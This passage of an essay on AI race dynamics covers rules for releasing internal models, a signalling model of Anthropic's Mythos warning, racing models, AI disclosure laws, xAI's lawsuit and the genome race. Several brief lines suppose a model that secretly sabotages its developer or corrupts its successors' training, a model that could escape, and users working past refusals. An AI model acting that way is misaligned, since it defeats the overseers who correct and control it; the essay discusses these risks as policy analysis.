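In practice, the release date would not stay at day 120. Under Amodei's rule, a lab could keep the model internal for a year and use it for research from day 90 onward, so its head start has no upper limit. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days begin at release, so each day the lab holds the model back also delays its own research. A lab that now sees public release as a distraction would want to release quickly. That should keep the gap between internal and public models small, but it also gives the lab a reason to rush safety testing.

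Some models may be too dangerous to release at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was outrunning human control dangerously fast. Patel replies that if a lab can't trust its safeguards with the public, it certainly shouldn't let the model build a more powerful successor. He thinks the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

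Patel's reply is stronger when the danger comes from the model itself than when it comes from the user. A model that might secretly sabotage its developer is probably more dangerous in a research center, where it could corrupt the training of its successors, than when helping a customer with a spreadsheet. But an obedient model that can design a bioweapon may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very unsafe with millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying until they get past its refusals. The lab has to solve that problem before a public release, but not necessarily before internal use. Patel would give labs time to build safeguards and would count a restricted version as a release. Under his proposal, Anthropic could have used Mythos for internal research as long as the public had Fable.

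*Beware delaying public deployment* takes the danger from users more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the risk of catastrophic misuse from Mythos-level models as quite low. For stronger models, it expects delays to reduce misuse in the short term but probably increase it in the long term, because defenders would get less practice and society would face bigger jumps in capability. These views are all tentative. The note also argues that a model too dangerous for either kind of use may be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or somebody could steal it.

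The same note describes faster AI research as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since other labs could use the model for their own research or distill it. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries couldn't get ahead while American labs were waiting. But if the refusals continued after the 90 days, the owner could use an unrestricted version of its model while its rivals could not. In the table, Patel's rule would then leave the owner with a head start. To remove that advantage, the lab would have to let rivals use the model for research too, which the refusals were meant to prevent.

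## Telling rivals how far ahead you are: the Claude Mythos warning of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, six weeks after its staff began using the first version. The model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to it and started Project Glasswing, a program to help defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

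Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, distinguishes what Anthropic revealed in the announcement from what it withheld. Anthropic disclosed its progress by publishing summaries of the model's benchmark results, but it kept the details of unrepaired flaws from the public. It reported those details through coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear about it first.

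A week later, on April 14, OpenAI expanded a program that gives vetted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. In a podcast episode dated April 21, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had started the program on February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and may have planned the expansion all along rather than hurrying to respond. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research. Ding notes that public records do not establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

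Better evidence comes from September, when OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. So news of a rival's progress can redirect a lab quickly, at least when the work is a mathematics problem and not a new frontier model.

### What a rival can infer from a warning

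Ding's model has two labs. If one finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability, it must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders take precautions, but the other lab hears it too and decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up. The warning contains no methods or test scores and proves only that the danger is real. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also some evidence of the first lab's progress.

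In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find a danger are technically advanced. Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the first lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It also has a downside of 3, which rises to 6 once the rival knows the danger is real, because of the added risk. After a warning, the rival therefore gains 4 by speeding up if the first lab is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't, so it speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 60%. With no news, it would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it would keep to its plan.

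A lab that warns gets a benefit of 4, partly from a safer world and partly from a subsidy for reporting. Verifying and preparing the report reduces its payoff by between 0 and 12. If the rival then speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead.

If the rival never responded to warnings, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would do better to speed up. If it always responded, advanced labs would warn only if the report cost less than 1, and the others if it cost less than 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, and the rival would lose money by speeding up. The rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings, 61% of them. Among labs with a danger to report, 18% of the advanced ones warn, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60%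 of warnings then come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

A larger subsidy persuades more labs to report, but it also makes each report more likely to provoke pursuit. Extra reports from advanced labs would push their share above 60%, so the rival responds more often until enough of them fall silent again. The table varies only the subsidy. The last column compares accident risk with a world in which nobody can warn:

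| Subsidy | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Warnings that provoke pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

In each of the first three rows, advanced labs send 60% of the warnings. A regulator who checked whether the warnings were accurate and still came from the same sort of lab would notice nothing wrong as the race intensified.

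### When a voluntary warning makes an accident less likely

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, even though some warnings provoke the rival. The top row is one example.

The reasoning uses only the lab's own choice. Let L be the lab's loss in an accident, σ the amount by which precautions cut the chance of one, and d the amount by which a faster rival raises it. The rival speeds up with probability x, which costs the lab Jx in lost business, and the report itself costs k. The lab warns only if the benefit covers all of this:

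$$L\sigma \ge k + Jx + L\,d\,x, \quad\text{or}\quad L(\sigma - d\,x) \ge k + Jx.$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is positive, so σ must be larger than dx. This means a lab that willingly accepts these costs must expect the precautions to prevent more harm than the pursuit causes.

A subsidy or any other outside reward, including publicity, breaks this guarantee, which is why Altman's remark matters. If the announcement won Anthropic customers or prestige, the company might have made it even if its net effect on safety was bad. The effect could still have been good, since moderate rewards improve safety in the table. The guarantee also fails if a faster rival endangers other people and the lab giving the warning ignores their losses, which is a realistic worry about AI.

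A confidential channel, which lets a lab warn defenders without telling its rival, works much better than a larger subsidy. Ding adds one to the third row of the table and assumes that it reaches fewer defenders, so each private report prevents only two thirds as much harm as a public one. An advanced lab now loses just 0.25 by reporting privately instead of publicly. Since it loses 3 if the rival pursues, it will go public only if the rival responds to at most one public warning in twelve. Pursuit per public warning falls from 61% to 8%. About a third of the advanced labs that report do so privately, more labs of both kinds report, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points.

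These numbers are illustrative, and the Mythos announcement fits the model imperfectly. Anthropic published benchmark results, so its rivals did not have to guess its progress from the warning alone. In the model, the rival holds back partly because it knows that the most advanced labs tend to keep quiet, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that the sender is advanced. Legal duties to report capabilities would also remove this reason for restraint. If every lab in the example had to report, the rival would put the chance that the sender is advanced at 70% and would always speed up.

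The model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival instead. Ding reports that *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies milestones that show rivals both that a goal is feasible and that the leader is further ahead, and finds that firms disclose them when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them. It is therefore hard to predict the effects of compulsory announcements from those of voluntary ones. If firms mostly announce when they expect to scare competitors off, competition could fall after voluntary announcements even though forcing every firm to announce would increase it.

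### Does knowing a rival's position calm a race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose to another team. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.4 it is 40% as bad.

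The teams may know nothing about anyone's capability, only their own, or everyone's. When they know everyone's, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Call the lead Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, or it can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the highest safe choice for the leader is

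$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or full safety if the lead is larger than e. Two teams that discover they are level will both cut safety to nothing.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero, because a small cut in safety would improve a team's odds of winning too little to be worth the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, since weak teams cut safety to stay competitive. If each team knows both capabilities, the risk is 42%.

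*Racing to the precipice* describes the extra danger from information as surprising, but information doesn't always add danger. If capability matters less, with a range of only 0 to 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the same calculation gives a risk of 50% when teams know nothing about capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when each also knows its rival's. In this case, learning about a rival makes the race safer on average for teams that already know their own strength.

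The formula for s also quantifies Bostrom's worry about openness. Enmity works much like the prize gap here. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by the winner to give away some of its profits, which lowers effective enmity and lets the leader be more careful. Publishing every method might lower enmity too, but it would also shrink the lead. If the lead fell by half and enmity by a quarter, the leader could maintain only two thirds as much safety as before.

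In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model races in which better performance improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory. How much a small lead helps varies from race to race. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while those who learn that they are close may cut more.

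### Being able to respond

In all of these models, each team makes one choice and cannot react to what the others do. A team that knows a rival's strength can therefore use that knowledge to decide how much safety to give up, but the two teams cannot use it to slow down together.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can react to each other, and secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder. Suppose two firms agree to advance at half speed, the fastest pace safety research can match, and each can hide a new model for four months. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains two months' worth of extra progress before its rival notices. The rival will then race too, but cannot easily undo the lead. At moderate levels of danger, the agreement holds only if the time models stay hidden is short enough. If the danger is low enough, the firms won't keep to the slower pace even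 if they see each other's new models immediately. If it is high enough, they can keep to it however long models stay hidden.

On this view the Mythos announcement may have helped, because rivals heard about the model well before any public release. Early news helps these firms protect an agreed slower pace. Ding's model has no such agreement, and a rival that gets early news learns only that it may be behind.

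*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related problem, in which each firm would like to stop for good but only if the other does. A firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both firms can end up racing until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind a rival that doesn't know it could stop too. The delay needed for this can be very long. In the paper's example, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in each period, and firms discount the future by about 10% a period. Both firms can keep racing until disaster only if the average delay is more than 15 periods.

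That calculation assumes each firm is sure its rival is rational. If a rival might be the kind that never stops, faster news can do harm before it does good. Say that each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. The example then gives three different outcomes:

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Can the firms avoid racing to disaster? |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | Possibly, if both stop at once |
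| 1 period | No |
| Half a period | Yes, because stopping first is worthwhile |

When the delay is long, waiting to see whether the rival has stopped is so dangerous that a firm may prefer to stop right away. A shorter delay makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. When the delay is very short, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and do the same.

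These firms need to know whether a rival is slowing down, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn only how capable their rivals are. The Mythos announcement gave rivals information about Anthropic's capabilities and very little about its future pace. It also left the reward for speed in place, whereas publishing findings removes that reward in Gan's model.

### How people behave in a simulated race

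Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simplified version of this situation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

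The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability that grew with the share of unsafe choices. For a player who always chose unsafe development, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Both players could see each other's choices, progress and risk throughout.

The final analysis covered 338 people, who chose unsafe development 58.4% of the time from the second round on. The share was 64.0% in the group with a 10% maximum risk, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. People in the 90% group chose it that often even though two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, compared with about 7 for two who never did.

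The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general taste for risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In unplanned analyses, which deserve less confidence, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That effect was barely statistically significant, and in another version it was not significant. When a player had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more risk in the estimates.

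So people seem to imitate what they see a rival do, which means visible restraint could spread as well as visible recklessness. The experiment can't show whether hiding the rival's position would have made players safer, since both players in every pair could see everything. It also left out shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Executives who fear a catastrophe for everyone might respond differently from strangers playing for a couple of pounds.

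### The missile gap

The United States went through a much larger test of what happens when a competitor learns its true position. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had developed as an intercontinental missile. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but part of his evidence came from spy flights he did not want to reveal.

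American reconnaissance satellites returned their first usable film in August 1960. By September 1961, an intelligence estimate had lowered its figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now think the true number was about four. The United States had far more, so the gap was in its favor.

Learning this did not end the American buildup. Kennedy had asked Congress for more missiles in March 1961, before the new estimate, and the program continued. Defense spending rose from about $50 billion in fiscal year 1961 to about $55 billion in 1964, although it fell as a share of the economy. By 1967 the country had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. Contracts, military planning and political promises all favored completing the buildup that the scare had started. An AI lab that has already committed to new data centers might also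 find it hard to slow down on learning that it is ahead.

The Soviet Union, which was behind, did not slow down either. In October 1961 the Pentagon's second-ranking official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. The following year Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for this weakness. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles rapidly and had roughly caught up with the American land-based force by 1970.

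The comparison with AI is loose, since neither government was competing for customers, and missiles in the field are easier to count than unreleased models. But Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw most of the American buildup, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. It could count existing Soviet launchers by satellite, but not how many more the Soviets intended to build.

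## What current AI disclosure rules make companies reveal

California and the European Union now require AI labs to publish some information about their models, and New York soon will. The required information is mostly about safety, and labs can keep their methods secret. California's law on training data comes closer to making them reveal commercial secrets, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block it.

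### Safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

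SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to state whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the report many labs already publish with a new model, can meet this requirement. For those labs, SB 53 mainly makes an existing practice mandatory.

Some information goes only to the state. According to a California Legislature analysis, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so officials may learn about the dangers of an unreleased model before any rival does.

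New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that both states' laws explicitly exempt trade secrets. In California, a lab that removes something from a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

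A rival can learn from these documents how dangerous a new model is and roughly how capable it is, but not how to build it, so the prize gap barely changes.

Congress could override both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to draft federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

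### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act requires more technical detail than either state law, but most of it goes to officials. The maker of a general-purpose model must document the model's design, training methods, main design choices and computing power used, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. This is much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so competitors see them only if somebody leaks them. Companies that build products on the model get a less detailed description of what it can and cannot do.

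Developers must publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the websites from which they collected the most material (for a large company, the top 10% of domains). Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

European officials could know more about a lab's methods than any of its competitors do. That may help the officials judge whether a model is safe, but it does little to reduce the incentive to race, because the lab can still profit from methods that only it and the officials know.

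### California's training data law

AB 2013, which California's governor signed in September 2024, applies to generative AI that Californians can use, whether free or paid. The developer must post a summary of its training data that covers 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft and national defense. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

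The rules differ in when they apply and how they treat secrets:

| Rule | Start date | When the public gets the information | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | At each release, plus a yearly framework | Lab may remove them |
| RAISE Act | Due January 2027 | At each release, plus a yearly framework | Lab may remove them |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | When the model goes on the market | Officials keep them confidential |
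| AB 2013 | January 2026 | Before each release or substantial update | No exemption |

The timing of disclosure limits how much any of these rules could shorten a lab's lead. In the earlier example, publishing the full method on release day shortened a four-month lead by only one month. AB 2013 requires a summary of the training data, which reveals much less than the full method, and a lab that keeps a model internal doesn't have to publish even that.

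### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It posted a short summary of its data the next day, but argued that the state might demand more.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI bases its case on the argument that companies are unlikely to pay for new products if they cannot protect the methods behind them. Supporters of total research transparency make almost the same prediction, but they would welcome that outcome.

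xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its ways of cleaning them. The motion gives an example from law. Many developers might train a model on the websites of federal and state courts, while some also find less obvious collections of legal documents. If a developer had to list its sources, competitors would see which ones they lacked and go and get them. Knowing the size of a dataset would help them estimate how much they were missing, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thought most useful.

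The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by Monsanto, that trade secrets can count as property. xAI makes two arguments that AB 2013 takes its secrets. First, the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so forced publication amounts to seizure. Second, even if it isn't a seizure, the law destroys so much of the secrets' value that the state must pay. In its motion, xAI cites a 2002 appeals court decision that stopped Massachusetts from forcing tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each cigarette brand. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

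California mainly responds that the law doesn't require anyone to reveal a trade secret. The law requires a high-level summary, which the state compares to other factual product information and which helps people judge a model's biases and limits. The state also argues that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

Hattingh, who analyzed the case before any ruling, thought the claim of outright seizure was especially weak. If xAI had invented a new rule for filtering data, it could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He knew of nobody who had ever won such a claim over trade secrets. The second claim has more precedent, and courts decide such claims by weighing the economic damage, the law's public purpose and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy.

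Companies' expectations of confidentiality matter most for future disclosure rules. In the Monsanto case, the Court found that the company had no claim over pesticide data it submitted after the law specified what the government might disclose, but did have a claim over data it had submitted earlier under a promise of confidentiality. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, so xAI has a better argument about its old models than its new ones. A government that announced a publication rule before labs made their discoveries would probably have a stronger legal position, although requiring labs to publish purely internal research would go further than requiring disclosure as a condition of selling a product.

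On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI had a right to sue and that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about the industry in general, and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

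xAI came closest on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than other speech, and found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. Still, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because nobody had yet shown whether the law demanded more than it needed to.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so it may not settle the constitutional questions.

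The summaries published so far suggest that xAI's competitors have little to gain from these disclosures. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says data collection began around 2018. Anyone who follows the industry could have guessed nearly all of that. xAI's summary is similarly broad. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off a rival, which may be true of an unusual source. However, companies can comply with the law by publishing summaries this general only if the state doesn't insist on more detail.

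California's best legal defense is that the summaries reveal nothing valuable, so the state isn't taking anything. But if that's true, AB 2013 also leaves the prize gap unchanged, which makes it a weak tool for slowing a race. If a future law made labs publish something valuable, xAI's argument would be much stronger, and a government that lost such a case might have to pay for every secret it made public. That could be enormously expensive under a plan like total research transparency.

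The summaries may still be useful for safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It says outsiders can't check whether a company has done this without information about the data. Hattingh adds that such information could help researchers tell whether a model saw test questions during training. Both uses might need more detail than the current summaries contain, and he thinks a confidential report to regulators could meet some of the need.

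### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment, and to have an internal team make sure those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee provide further oversight.

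The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so it doesn't reveal their methods to rivals. It also gives rivals little reassurance, because a lab that is hurrying only because it expects the others to hurry would learn nothing about their pace.

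Gan applied his model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from finishing early. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since none of them limits speed.

Audits could still push labs to do more safety work. Gan tested a stronger version of this, in which every lab must spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research. The labs respond by going faster. Once safety research has removed more of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so the labs have less reason to wait. In the table, the third column uses Gan's formulas to work out the risk if the labs had kept their original research share of 50%:

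| Required safety share | Research share the labs choose | Risk if they stayed at 50% | Risk at the speed they choose | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the second and third rows, the labs cancel about a quarter of the improvement by speeding up. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

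The offset may be smaller in reality. In the last row, the labs have no computing power left for customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out their revenue. A real lab that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. Even with the offset, the extra safety research lowers the risk considerably, so the accord could do some good if it led labs to spend much more on safety, though it doesn't require them to.

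The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow down would probably raise more, and the labs might want a law to protect them before making one.

### Effects on spending and release dates

It would be hard to measure whether any of these rules has changed research spending or release dates. SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect on the same day and cover all the leading American labs, so there is no comparable group of unaffected labs. Labs were also spending more in 2026 for many reasons unrelated to these rules. The accord is also only about two months old.

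Europe offers a slightly better comparison, because a company can release a model elsewhere first. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about privacy law and began before the AI Act's disclosure duties applied. It also affected where Meta offered the model, which is different from how fast the company developed it.

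## The human genome and protein structures: races under compulsory data release

Some biologists have worked under much stronger disclosure rules than AI labs face today. From 1996, scientists in the Human Genome Project were supposed to put their data online within a day of producing it. Scientists who work out the shapes of proteins must deposit their results in a public database if they want to publish in a journal. Both groups raced anyway, although profit was not the main prize for either.

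### Publishing the genome every night

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. In February 1996 its leading scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed on rules later called the Bermuda Principles. Labs would post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters on their websites, preferably daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. An earlier American policy had allowed labs up to six months to release their data.

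*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of early data release to biologists studying a small worm, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work. The genome project had the same needs. It set up a public index of the stretches of DNA each lab planned to sequence, so that other labs could avoid duplicating the work. From 1997 a lab could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, which made it hard to reserve a stretch and then not release its sequence.

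Daily release also helped block patents, since an inventor generally can't patent something already public. The drug company Merck had used the same tactic in 1994. It worried that other companies' broad patents on gene fragments would obstruct drug research, so it paid a university lab to publish such fragments within 48 hours. By August 1995 the lab had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck made its money from drugs, so it presumably gained more from free access to the sequences than it would have from owning some of them.

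Some scientists hated the rule. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the Bermuda meeting, thought a lab needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machine was running properly. Compliance was uneven, and in 1997 some centers were releasing data only once a quarter.

The funders had considerable leverage, however, because the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing and could shut others out of the project. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to its scientists' data. It dropped the arrangement for its human sequencing labs after American officials warned that this would exclude Germany from the project. The ministry later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' head start, though the scheme had been short-lived.

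### Celera's plan to sell the genome

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter, who had argued against the Bermuda Principles in the journal *Science*, became head of Celera, a new company that intended to sequence the whole human genome within three years. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent some genes and release data to the public every three months, far less often than the public project did.

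The public project soon moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first, to get most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible. Celera started sequencing in 1999. The two sides announced something like a tie at the White House in 2000 and published their drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, while the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

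Only the public project released its data as it went. Celera could download that data and combine it with its own, but it released most of its own data only with the 2001 draft, and even then restricted its use. Anyone could view the sequence for free, and academics could use it in noncommercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a license to turn it into a product.

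By then, the public project had left Celera with little exclusive data. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced when it published its draft, about 6% of the human genes known at the time of her study. It was also publicly known that the public project would cover these genes by 2003. Drug companies still reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per lab. Venter said this was because the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it."

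A head start of two years at most was therefore worth a lot of money, even with a known end date. The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* puts Celera's total income from selling access at hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to a news report reposted in GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information*, Celera's effort to become the "Bloomberg of biology" faltered quickly because the public project gave away much the same information. Celera ousted Venter in 2002 and turned to developing drugs. In 2005 it closed the subscription service and gave its human, mouse and rat data to a public database.

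The genome race is good evidence that publishing a finding can destroy the profit from hoarding it. Francis Collins, who led the public project, said he would be surprised if another company planned a business around subscriptions to such basic data. But the race was already over when the profit disappeared.

### Whether publication slowed the genome race

The scientists on the public genome project hurried even though they had to publish everything. They had no data to sell, but they sped up when Celera, a rival that did, appeared. They wanted credit and control of the genome, and they competed by publishing quickly, because Celera could not charge for any gene they published first.

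The effect on Celera is harder to judge. Free data from the public project reduced what the company could hope to earn, which should have made the race less attractive. But it also gave Celera useful material and made speed more urgent, because it shortened the time Celera had to sell its own data. A one-month delay uses up about 4% of a seller's remaining time if the product will be free in two years, but less than 1% if it will be free in ten.

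It is also unclear how much time the contest saved. Williams notes that many observers credit Celera's entry for the public project's faster schedule, but she does not estimate the effect. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had proposed daily release, already believed they could finish before 2005 with ordinary improvements to existing methods, so the project might have gained some of the two years without Celera.

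Openness probably reduced racing inside the public project. Labs could see each other's data and plans, and none could keep a sequence for itself. But they had also divided up the genome and depended on the same few funders, so publication may not account for most of the reduction.

The genome race is therefore a poor test of Gan's model, in which every lab publishes. Celera was more like the foreign rivals he worried about.

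### What Celera's restrictions cost later research

A gene's sequence becomes much more useful once someone links the gene to a disease or another trait. Williams counted scientific papers about such links and checked which genes laboratories used in diagnostic tests. She compared Celera's genes with those the public project sequenced in the same year:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes sequenced in 2001 |
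|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. This probably overstates the loss, because some public labs had targeted genes of known medical importance, leaving Celera with less promising ones on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the estimated loss fell to between 20 and 30%.

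She then followed the same genes over time. Papers about a gene became more frequent in the first year after Celera's protection ended, and remained so. Comparing each gene with itself avoids most of the problem of less promising genes.

Her last comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year, but several years later scientists still knew of fewer links to traits for the 2003 group. The results are consistent with one extra year of protection causing the loss of a year of research, which scientists did not later make up.

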